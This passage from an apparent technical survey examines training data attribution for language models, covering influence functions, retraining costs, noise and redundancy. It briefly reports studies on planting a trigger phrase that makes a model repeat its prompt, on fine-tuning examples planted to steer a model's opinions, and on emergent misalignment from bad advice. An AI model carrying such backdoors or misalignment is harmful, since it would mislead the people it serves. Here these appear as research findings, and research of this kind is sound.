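| Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts | 0.01 |

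The method in the last row searches by meaning, and it predicted almost nothing about the results of retraining. The curvature correction also makes a large difference, but even EK-FAC ranked the subsets only roughly correctly.

Part of the shortfall can come from noise in the test. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how random variation between training runs lowers the measured correlation:

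> measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + *v*/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of seeds per subset, and *v* is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimated *v* at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With the usual five seeds, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.39 for the classifier and 0.48 for GPT-2. With one seed, it would appear as 0.24 for the classifier. Comparing LDS values from different experiments is therefore risky unless the noise is similar. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate the noise from two seeds, which matches the accuracy of the five-seed procedure with two to five times fewer training runs.

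That saving is still far too small to make the test practical for pretraining. Park and colleagues recommend training 100 to 500 models, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used 100 subsets with several seeds for each. If pretraining a model takes a month, training 100 models, each on half the corpus, would take more than four years on the same hardware, even with one seed per subset. Li and colleagues considered the test infeasible for the two larger models they studied.

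The LDS is also a weak test of influence estimates for single documents, because it removes half the corpus at a time. To check leave-one-out effects, Li and colleagues had to use a corpus of only 1,024 short passages. They picked 50 passages at random and trained models with each one missing, using 50 seeds per passage. Including 50 runs on the full set, this took 2,550 runs. LoRIF's ranking of the 50 passages had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured ranking, and LoGRA's had 0.36. Each passage was about a thousandth of the data. A page in C4 is a far smaller share, and no feasible number of seeds would separate its effect from the noise.

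### Removing the documents with the highest scores

Testing only the top of a ranking takes fewer runs. A researcher removes the documents that score highest for a query, retrains, and checks whether the model gets worse at that query. Li and colleagues did this for ten passages of held-out text, with three seeds for each removal. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. The table gives the results for LoRIF.

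| Share of training data removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (128 passages) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The right-hand column is more convincing. Removing data also shortens training, which may partly explain the rise in the middle column. But removing the lowest-scoring passages made the model *better* at the query despite the shorter training, so LoRIF had correctly identified text that hurt the model's performance on that query.

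One way to test an influence estimate is to remove the pages it identifies as influential and retrain the model. At web scale, this requires a new pretraining run for each query. The model's output may also stay the same if many of the remaining pages support the same answer.

Chang and colleagues therefore used a substitute called *tail-patch*, which takes less compute. It trains the finished model for one more step on the documents that a method retrieved and measures how much more probable the answer becomes. Li and colleagues used it for their two larger models. Tail-patch is a real intervention, but it measures what the finished model learns from seeing a document again, which may differ from what it learned the first time. It also favours gradient-based methods, which are designed to estimate the effect of a small change to the finished weights.

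### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model's predictions. Either influence methods often miss the real source of an answer, or the passages that state a fact are not the ones that affect the model's predictions most.

Park and colleagues had met the same puzzle in a setting where they could retrain. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on short passages that other researchers had labelled with the facts they express. On a measure that equals 1 if the first relevant passage is always at the top of the list and 0.5 if it is always second, BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. Then they chose 50 questions that the model answered correctly and fine-tuned it again with different passages missing:

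- Removing the passages that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%.
- Removing the passages that BM25 ranked highest lowered it by 10%.
- Removing the passages labelled as stating the facts lowered it by 12%.

The model still answered most of the questions after the last of these removals, which deleted all the direct evidence from the fine-tuning data if the labels were complete. Park and colleagues suggest three reasons. Some labels may be wrong. The model may combine facts, such as learning from one passage that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it work out what to call a person from Korea. The model may also have partly known some of the facts from pretraining.

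In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with larger models. They gave each fact ten supporting passages and counted how many a method ranked in its top 50. Then they removed the method's ten top-ranked passages and fine-tuned again. LESS is a gradient-based method.

| Model | Supporting passages found by BM25 | Found by LESS | Facts correct after removing BM25's picks | After removing LESS's picks |
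|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78% | 17% | 49% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86% | 17% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 4% | 39% | 29% |

For the largest model, LESS found almost none of the supporting passages, but removing the passages it selected hurt the model more than removing those selected by BM25. Jiao and colleagues give no figure for removing random passages, so the table shows which method did better but not how well either did.

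They also designed a test in which shared words are a less reliable guide. They altered half of the training examples for certain answers, such as by replacing "Poland" with "France" throughout, and then tried to trace the model's wrong answers back to the altered examples. BM25 found 31% of these examples for Pythia 1B, compared with 50% for LESS. For Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares the directions of gradients found 63%, but so did a simple comparison of internal representations. An influence method is therefore not always needed to beat a word search.

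In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between sentences that show a grammatical pattern and sentences that teach it to a model. They trained five small models on Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself". For each pattern, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that show it directly. They then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest EK-FAC scores, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order.

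For every pattern, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences that show the pattern directly. However, Dai and colleagues could make the second comparison for only five patterns, and many direct examples remained in the corpus.

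A large fall in accuracy can also mean that the removed text was useful in general. To check this, Dai and colleagues tested each retrained model on the other patterns. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by only 0.3.

These retraining experiments are strong evidence that the training examples that state a fact can differ from those that cause a model to output it. But they don't show that every irrelevant-looking result is a hidden cause. On Olmo 3 7B, Li and colleagues had another language model rate the relevance of each method's top result from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with tail-patch scores.

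| Method | Relevance | Increase in probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing internal representations | 2.83 | 0.14 points |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.55 points |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99 points |

The first two rows show the familiar trade-off, but LoRIF did better on both measures. LoRIF and LoGRA estimate the same quantity, but LoRIF can keep more detail from each gradient. So some of LoGRA's irrelevant results were probably errors that a better approximation removed.

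### Invented facts and filtered corpora

One way to separate the two explanations is to use facts that the model can have learned from only one set of documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does this with CATT, a benchmark of invented facts. If *N* training documents support a fact, an attribution method should rank those documents in the first *N* places. The benchmark measures *recall*, the share of those documents that the method ranks there. A model cannot guess an invented fact from general knowledge, so it is much harder to argue that the real cause lay elsewhere.

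Recall falls as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50. Adding distractors (other documents mixed into the training data) lowers recall even more. In a version with 25 facts and distractors, no influence method that scored whole documents had a recall above 0.3, whatever the number of documents per fact, while BM25 found every document.

Part of the reason is that documents stating a well-learned fact produce almost no gradient. The usual loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Raising the token's raw score by a small amount lowers the loss by (1 − *p*) times that amount. If the model already gives the token a probability of 0.99, this factor is only 0.01. When many documents state the same fact, their gradients all shrink together. The *log-odds*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), avoid this problem because their slope with respect to the raw score is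 always 1. TRAK already used them for the query.

Besides using the log-odds, the study counts only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A long page may contain one sentence about the fact and hundreds of unrelated tokens, whose small random scores add up. With 50 facts and distractors, the recall of one version of LoGRA ranged from 0.00 to 0.94 depending only on how the tokens were scored.

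The repair works less well with more facts. With distractors and ten documents per fact, LoGRA's recall fell from 0.90 for 25 facts to 0.54 for 50 and 0.52 for 100. In a related task about learning rules, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.78 to 0.56 over the same range. The number of facts mattered less overall than distractors or the number of documents per fact, but a web-scale corpus has far more of all three. The repaired scores also no longer estimate how removing a document would change the loss. They are better for finding the source of a fact, and would need a separate test as predictions of retraining.

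Sindlinger and colleagues built a test from real text, using the pairs of models described earlier, one trained on a full corpus and the other on a filtered version. They filtered out both facts and grammatical patterns. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the filter also caught other names for the same place and words like "Polish". The researchers then tested whether each model preferred a correct sentence to one that differed from it in a single respect. Since they know which sentences contain the fact or pattern, they can check whether an influence function ranks those sentences highest.

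The paired models make such a check meaningful because they show whether a model needed sentences such as those linking Warsaw and Poland. The models lost little accuracy without such sentences, so for many facts they did not need them, and an influence function that ranked other text higher could well have been right. Without the paired models, that ranking would have looked like a failure. CATT does not have this ambiguity, so its low recall figures are stronger evidence of error. Sindlinger and colleagues also computed influence for only a subsample of the corpus, so even in this small experiment the most important sentence could have been missing from the ranking.

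### Toxic text and bad advice

Facts have recognisable sources, but developers often want to trace a habit, such as producing toxic text. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each document contributed to a varied set of toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring documents, and retrained the model from scratch.

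Removing up to a tenth of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but also raised the model's perplexity by 21% and lowered its accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

Coalson and colleagues put much of the blame on the scores. Documents with high scores were often full of punctuation and common words like "the", and a single score for a long document can hide one toxic line. They made three changes:

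- They subtracted each document's influence on harmless completions, so that text useful for writing in general no longer ranked high.
- They scored each token separately, and selected about 2% of all tokens.
- They kept the selected tokens in the corpus but trained the model to give them a *low* probability.

Changing both the scores and the intervention reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with ordinary training. Because both changed, the result doesn't show that the new scores correctly predict the effect of removal. Coalson and colleagues argue that deleting tokens is not enough, since a model can still learn from the toxic text that remains. The first experiment may therefore have failed partly because toxicity has too many sources, and not only because the ranking was poor.

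Gradient-based scores can also fail to distinguish unsafe training examples from examples of refusing unsafe requests. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well each method picked them out, on a scale where 1 is perfect. EK-FAC scored 0.57 on Pythia 1B, but its score fell to 0.31 when the harmless examples included polite refusals of toxic requests. Wildguard, which classifies each example from its text alone, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Deleting the documents that EK-FAC flagged would have removed some of the examples that teach a model to refuse.

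Results are better for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject starts to behave badly in general. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples with high estimated influence made models more misaligned, and that fine-tuning on examples with low estimated influence made them less misaligned. It was less effective to select examples by how wrong and assertive their advice was. But the most influential examples differed from model to model, and the researchers could not find what they had in common. Influence scores can therefore guide an intervention even when researchers cannot explain them.

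### Methods that follow training step by step

SOURCE, TracIn and similar methods use the path that training took, and testing them requires a different counterfactual. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed an example from one training step, repeated all the later steps exactly as before, and measured the change at the end of training. They compared these measured effects with the methods' estimates.

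The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current gradient. Developers normally train language models with AdamW, which scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, so one document also affects the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formulas that accounts for this. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects.

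| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step as linear. The error was larger when the learning rate was high, and it accumulated over the steps after the document. In experiments with small image classifiers, the rankings were almost perfect for examples used in the last few steps and steadily worse for earlier ones. A very large number of steps follow a page used early in a language model's pretraining, so these estimates are likely to be least reliable for much of the corpus.

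*MathaMAGICal* (2026) avoids the problem by tracing only a short window of training. It compares two small models, one pretrained on web text and the other on code, after both trained on the same arithmetic data for 800 steps. Scores for windows within the arithmetic phase had an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996 for the two models, far above the values for whole training runs in the GPT-2 experiments.

The researchers also removed whole families of examples and repeated 600 steps of training. Removing worked examples reduced the number of correct answers to 0 out of 200 for both models, while removing the same amount of random data left averages of 129.5 and 160.5 correct answers. Removing basic arithmetic facts reduced the number of correct answers by 16.5 and 7 more than random removal did. Removing verbal descriptions of the procedures caused no extra loss.

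The scores would have been easy to misread without this test. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of data. A type of document can be indispensable even if many documents of that type are scored as harmful.

Even a near-perfect LDS also shows only that the estimates are accurate for causes inside the window. After the arithmetic phase, the model pretrained on code answered 130 of the 200 questions correctly, and the one pretrained on web text answered 26. Both had seen the same arithmetic data, so the difference must come from pretraining, which is outside the window. And the experiment used a single artificial arithmetic task, where families of examples are much easier to separate than on the web.

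### Matching the evidence to the claim

When retraining is too expensive, researchers sometimes check an attribution by *unlearning*. They train the finished model further to suppress what it learned from certain text, then see which abilities get worse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which Matlin and colleagues used targeted unlearning and found that social and technical abilities depended on different training data.

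Unlearning is a poor substitute for training without the data, although it is a natural test of influence functions because both start from the finished weights. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on independent facts, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. If a model can no longer answer where Chopin grew up after unlearning a set of pages about Curie, it didn't necessarily learn about Chopin from those pages.

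The choice of test questions also limits the conclusions. A benchmark tests only part of an ability, so text that matters for one set of history questions may not matter for history in general. And if a model scores 27% on questions with four possible answers, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, removing data cannot lower the score by much, even if the model learned something from that data.

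The paper focuses mainly on developers who use attribution to decide what to train on next. It argues that neither influence scores on a single benchmark nor an unlearning test can establish that *more* of some kind of text would improve a model, because both concern text the model has already seen. To get evidence that more would help, developers have to train a model with the additional text and compare it with one trained without it.

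## Retraining experiments and what they cost

The most direct way to find out what a document contributed to a model is to retrain the model without it. Researchers have done this with small models and short stretches of training, but nobody can afford to do it for every document in a web-scale corpus. Results also vary by chance, so even one rerun per document wouldn't be enough.

### One rerun per document

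A common rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about four more operations per parameter.

For a model with one billion parameters and a single pass over C4's 154 billion tokens, the rule gives about 9.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Repeating that run once for each of C4's 365 million documents, leaving that document out, would take about 3.4 × 10²⁹ operations.

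Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Rerunning the small model once for each C4 document would take about 670 times as many. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rougher figure for 2026. It reports that Anthropic has stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. A commenter replied that the company's largest models may have used more. With 10²⁶ operations, the small model could be rerun about 108,000 times, enough to test one C4 document in 3,400.

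The total computation needed to retrain a model once for each document, leaving that document out, grows roughly with the square of the corpus size, because a larger corpus has more documents to remove and makes each rerun longer. For a model with seven billion parameters trained on the Olmo 3 mixture, these reruns would take about 10³³ operations, nearly two million times as many as training Grok 4 took.

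A rerun can start from a snapshot saved just before the batch that contained the document, because it is the same as the original run up to that point. If each document occurs once, at a random point in training, this halves the average compute per rerun. For C4, the reruns would still take as much compute as more than 300 Grok 4 runs.

### Changing one row of one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single training example on small models. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Training took 9,536 steps, and each step used a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, they replaced one row of the batch with a row that contained a 194-token passage. They used eight seeds for each of four conditions:

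- a passage about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, whom the corpus mentions four times
- a similar passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington
- a string of random characters
- no replacement

Runs with the same seed had bitwise identical weights until the replacement. Every later step was deterministic, so any difference between these runs came from the replaced row.

Speck and Shepard then tested how well the models predicted each passage, comparing models trained on it with models trained on the other person's passage in the same position. The table gives the improvement in loss in *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms. An improvement of 0.04 nats makes each token about 4% more probable on average.

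| Passage | Improvement after 50 steps | Improvement at the end of training | Detection limit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real person | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the improvement appeared with all eight seeds for both passages. At the end of training, neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

When Speck and Shepard compared changed models with unchanged ones at the end of training, the largest difference, 0.052 nats, was on a passage that the changed models had never seen. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds, and they attribute it to drift shared by the changed runs. Anyone who simply compared models with and without the new row would have mistaken this drift for an effect of the passage.

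The experiment also measured the effect on the model's prediction of the passage itself, where it should be easiest to find. The effect on the model's answer to a question about Gizmo Harrington could well be smaller.

### What a null result shows

The detection limit in the table is the smallest true effect the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. The two null results look alike, but the one with the lower detection limit is much stronger evidence that any effect is small.

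For the invented person, the limit of 0.025 nats is well below the early effect of 0.039. The experiment would very probably have detected the early effect if it had lasted in full, so the failure to detect it is good evidence that it faded. This does not show that the effect disappeared, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.03 nats, and the models could have kept more than half of the early improvement.

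For the real person, the limit of 0.079 nats is nearly twice the early effect, so the experiment would probably have missed the effect even if none of it had faded. The confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.05, which includes both zero and the full early effect. This null result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the models forgot the passage.

A lower detection limit requires many more runs, because halving the limit takes four times as many seeds. Detecting an effect of 0.0025 nats on the invented person's passage would take roughly 600 seeds. With two runs per seed and 9.8 hours per run, testing this one passage on a very small model would take about 16 months of training.

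### The same data, another model

Retraining experiments need to be repeated even when the seed stays the same. Speck and Shepard measured the distance between the final weights of each model trained with a replaced row and those of its counterpart trained on the original data. On average, it was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. It was almost the same whether the new row contained prose or random characters, and it kept growing as the models forgot the passage. Replacing the row had changed the course of training, but the row's content could not be inferred from the distance.

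The changed models still behaved much like their twins. Speck and Shepard compared pairs of trained models by building models with weights partway between the two and measuring how much the loss rose. It rose by about 0.15 nats between a changed model and its twin, but by 4.93 nats between models with different seeds. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of a document's influence.

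Suppose a developer removes the Curie biography, trains again with the same seed, and finds that "Warsaw" has become less probable. The removal caused the change in that run, but removing an unrelated document, such as a soup recipe, might have caused a change of the same size. The developer therefore cannot tell from a single rerun whether the biography's content mattered. If the seed also changes, the developer cannot even tell whether the removal caused the change.

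Influence estimates have the same problem. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, then trained it again with the positions of two training examples swapped and the order of the others unchanged. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave one of the two swapped examples very different scores in the two runs.

Panda and colleagues define influence in a way that accounts for this variation. A document is influential if someone who sees only the result of training can easily tell whether the document was in the data. In the simplest case, the results with and without the document form two bell curves of equal width. The influence, μ, is then the distance between their centres divided by their standard deviation.

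In the invented example of five pairs of training runs, the probability of "Warsaw" averaged 0.91 with the biography and 0.90 without it, with a standard deviation of about 0.023, so μ was about 0.43. If the results followed bell curves, someone who saw one model's probability could correctly guess whether that model had trained on the biography about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

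Examples are harder to rank by influence outside the bell-curve case. Panda and colleagues imagine two examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will train only once has more reason to remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best has more reason to remove the second, so no single ranking is right for both. However, they prove that when training consists of many similar steps, the comparison approaches the bell-curve case, where μ is enough to rank all examples.

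Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run by comparing, at each step, the test example's gradient with the gradients of batches that include the data and batches that don't. Panda and colleagues used it to find fine-tuning examples planted to steer the opinions of Llama 3.1 8B. But the algorithm uses variation between steps in place of variation between runs, so it estimates the effect of removing the data rather than measuring it.

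Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave open how to compare the two sets of results. One can compare their averages, their spread, or the overall distance between the distributions. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more across the trained models.

Under certain assumptions, influence functions provably approximate the results of unrolled differentiation after long training, even when the loss has no single minimum. This is a better justification for using influence functions on neural networks than the original derivation. However, the demonstrations were on small tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete, so they don't show how accurate the estimates are for a language model.

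### Smaller models and substitute experiments

Researchers who can't afford repeated pretraining runs use cheaper designs. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, argue that each of these designs saves computing power by adding an assumption. They assess the designs with four questions from the social sciences:

- **Statistical validity.** Are there enough observations for a reliable estimate?
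- **Internal validity.** Does the estimate reflect a causal effect, or could a confounder explain it?
- **External validity.** Does the effect also occur in the model of interest?
- **Construct validity.** Did the experiment change and measure the right things?

Only one row differed between paired runs in Speck and Shepard's experiment, so any difference between their results can be attributed to that row with high confidence. It is much less certain that the findings would hold for other model sizes, corpora or points in training, because the experiment used only one of each.

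Proxy models raise the same doubt about external validity. A researcher who trains small models with and without some data has to assume that the effect will be similar in a large one. Small models can predict some things very well. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek's researchers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the computing power. But the data that works best for small models can change when other training settings change, and a small model cannot show what affects an ability that only larger models have. Researchers have to check with a larger run to find out whether a proxy result carries over.

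Researchers can also keep the full-sized model and replace retraining with something that takes less compute, such as fine-tuning the finished model on the documents in question. But this may not measure the effect those documents have in pretraining. Fine-tuning often repeats each example several times and ends soon afterwards, whereas in pretraining a model may train on a web page once and then on billions of tokens of other text. König and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate how much private information a model leaks from its pretraining data. For the same reason, an influence method that passes a test on fine-tuning data may do worse on pretraining data.

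### Comparing published models

Comparing existing models requires no new training. A researcher could collect published models, record what is known about their training, and look for features associated with better answers. König and colleagues consider confounding the main danger. For example, newer models need less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better network designs may explain this, but newer training data also tends to resemble the benchmarks more closely. Design and data have changed over the same years, so comparing old and new models can't easily separate their effects.

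In principle, a researcher could adjust for the training data using the backdoor formula, but few large models are documented completely enough for this. Pooling model families gives a larger sample but averages over effects that may differ between families.

Some researchers have tried to remove the difference in data by fine-tuning every model on text relevant to the benchmark before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how well each model adapts to the task after extra training rather than what it learned in pretraining.

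### Comparing documents within one run

A single training run can also provide its own comparison group. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used a method from economics called *difference-in-differences* to estimate how much models memorise. They compared text that the model had trained on with held-out text that it had not, and measured how its predictions of each changed over time:

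> effect = (change for the training text) − (change for the held-out text)

An example with invented numbers shows why to subtract changes. The entries are average log-probabilities per token, so a number closer to zero means a better prediction.

| Text | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −2.50 | −2.30 | +0.20 |
| Held-out text | −2.40 | −2.28 | +0.12 |

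The estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Because the batch was harder text from the start, comparing only the "after" figures would wrongly suggest that training on the batch had made the model slightly worse at predicting it.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that if the model had never trained on the batch, its predictions of the batch would have improved as much as its predictions of the held-out text. Nobody can check this directly, because the model did train on the batch. But it is a weaker assumption than that the batch and the held-out text are equally hard to predict. The method also assumes that training on text has no effect before it happens.

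Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Snapshots were available only every 1,000 steps, so they treated the million or so sequences between two snapshots as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each group. The estimates are therefore averages for large groups and do not show the effect of any individual document. However, they apply to the actual Pythia models rather than to an average over models trained with different seeds.

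The larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass over the data, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent groups. Speck and Shepard's results fit this pattern, since they inserted their passages early and found no effect at the end. But their models were near the small end of the Pythia range, and a larger model might have retained more.

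Lesci and colleagues also found that they could predict the pattern of memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter model from much smaller models, such as the one with 410 million parameters. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models were less useful. This supports using proxy models to study average memorisation, as long as they are not too small.

### Ten experiments in one run

A single training run can also test several controlled changes to the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 from scratch on 210 billion tokens and carried out ten experiments in that run, which together changed 1.8% of the training data. One experiment added facts about invented people and things, another added the answers to benchmark questions, and a third planted a trigger phrase that made the model repeat its prompt.

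Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave similar results. Including benchmark answers four times in the training data inflated the model's score by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times inflated it by 19 points. The model also completed 74.4% of one set of test sequences word for word, although they did not appear in that form in its training data. This agrees with what Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues found when they removed matching text.

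In the experiment on invented facts, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts every 1,000 training steps and adjusted how often they appeared in later training data. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. Researchers can use this method to study how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it, which a single removal cannot show.

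The design assumes that the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by briefly continuing training from a snapshot, with the data for one experiment making up about 1% of the text, and measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They first tried the test on benchmarks they expected to affect one another. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 points, which showed that the test can detect such effects. They found no significant effects of their own experiments on one another, but they did not consider the test suitable for the experiment on verbatim completion. The test is also itself a substitute experiment, because it uses a short stretch of training to predict what will happen over a full run.

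The ten experiments dealt with very different things, which probably helped keep them separate. Web documents overlap much more. If one experiment removed the Curie biography and another removed a page on Polish chemists, both removals could change the probability of "Warsaw", and a single run could not separate their effects. A single run also could not test the removal of every document, because no corpus would be left.

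### When documents affect one another

Every document in a training run updates the same weights, so training on one document can change how well the model predicts another. König and colleagues call this *interference* and note that it has received little attention from researchers. A 2026 experiment on Olmo 2 shows that the effect can be large.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token stage that follows the main pretraining of Olmo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real text, matched by source, length and difficulty. A coin toss decided which document from each pair to insert into the training data. The inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. They compared their run with the Allen Institute for AI's published one, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data.

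Banaei and colleagues' main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. On average, inserting a document improved the model's predictions of that document by 0.022 nats per token more than its predictions of the document's partner. This is slightly below the lower of Speck and Shepard's two detection limits, but Banaei and colleagues could detect it easily because thousands of pairs reduced the standard error to 0.0004.

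But the model also got better at predicting documents that nobody had inserted. Its predictions improved by 0.042 nats per token on papers from the preprint server arXiv that were in neither model's training data. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. On Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts that nobody had inserted, the improvements were 0.011 and 0.007. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so training on some papers probably made the model better at predicting others. Banaei and colleagues could not rule out that hardware also caused slight differences between the two runs. Variation between seeds is an unlikely explanation, since two official runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats on average.

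Without the matched partners, the effect of inserting a document would have looked about twice as large. Subtracting the partner's improvement corrects this, but the resulting 0.022 nats is only the extra effect of a document on the model's predictions of that same document. It excludes the document's effect on predictions of similar text, the effect that matters most when asking, for example, where a model learned Curie's birthplace.

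Difference-in-differences has the same limitation. If training on a batch also improves predictions of the held-out text, the method subtracts that improvement and underestimates the total effect of the batch.

The snapshots show that a document's final effect depends on how much the model first learned from it and how much it then forgot. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps had a large early effect, but at most 21% of it remained at the end. Documents inserted after step 20,000 had a much smaller early effect, because the learning rate had fallen, but the model retained up to 82% of it. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents had similar effects on the finished model. Someone who examined only the finished model could wrongly conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

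The effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Inserting an arXiv paper twice improved predictions by 0.040 nats, eight times by 0.159 and 32 times by 0.726. After both models went through the full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect of a single insertion remained.

Banaei and colleagues could rarely tell whether the model had trained on a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, they identified only 3.8% of those inserted once. Short, formulaic Stack Exchange posts were easier to identify, and they caught 52% of these with a threshold set for that source alone. Detecting training on a whole collection was more reliable, and thirteen matched pairs were enough to do so 80% of the time.

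Seed noise accounted for far less of the variation than the uneven effects of the whole set of insertions on other documents, possibly along with differences in hardware. Comparing against an official run with a different seed worked almost as well as comparing against the one with the same seed. Inserting thousands of documents together made the experiment affordable, but it also made the effect of each one harder to isolate.

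## Outputs supported by many documents at once

In the retraining experiments, noise was the main obstacle to measuring what one document contributed. Researchers can reduce noise with more training runs, but that doesn't help with *redundancy*, where several documents each support the same output. When many documents state the same fact, removing any one of them has no effect, even if removing all of them would leave the model unable to produce the fact.

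### Forty documents and a threshold

Suppose 40 documents in a corpus state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and a model learns this fact if its training data includes at least 10 of them. (The numbers are invented, and real learning is more gradual.) The model trained on the full corpus answers "Warsaw" when asked where she was born.

Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" as long as its training corpus contains at least 10 of the 40 documents that support that answer. Removing any one document leaves 39, so the answer stays the same and all 40 leave-one-out effects are zero. The answer changes only when at least 31 of the documents are removed.

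Training on random halves of the corpus, as in the linear datamodeling score, hardly helps. Suppose each document has a 50% chance of being in the sample. A given document then matters only if exactly 9 of the other 39 are in the sample, which has a probability of

> C(39, 9) / 2³⁹ ≈ 0.0004

where C(39, 9) is the number of ways to choose 9 documents from 39. The model would fail to learn the fact in only about one sample in 2,900. Even a researcher who trained 500 models, the most that Park and colleagues recommend, would have an 84% chance of seeing "Warsaw" every time. The results would then contain no information about which documents support the answer.

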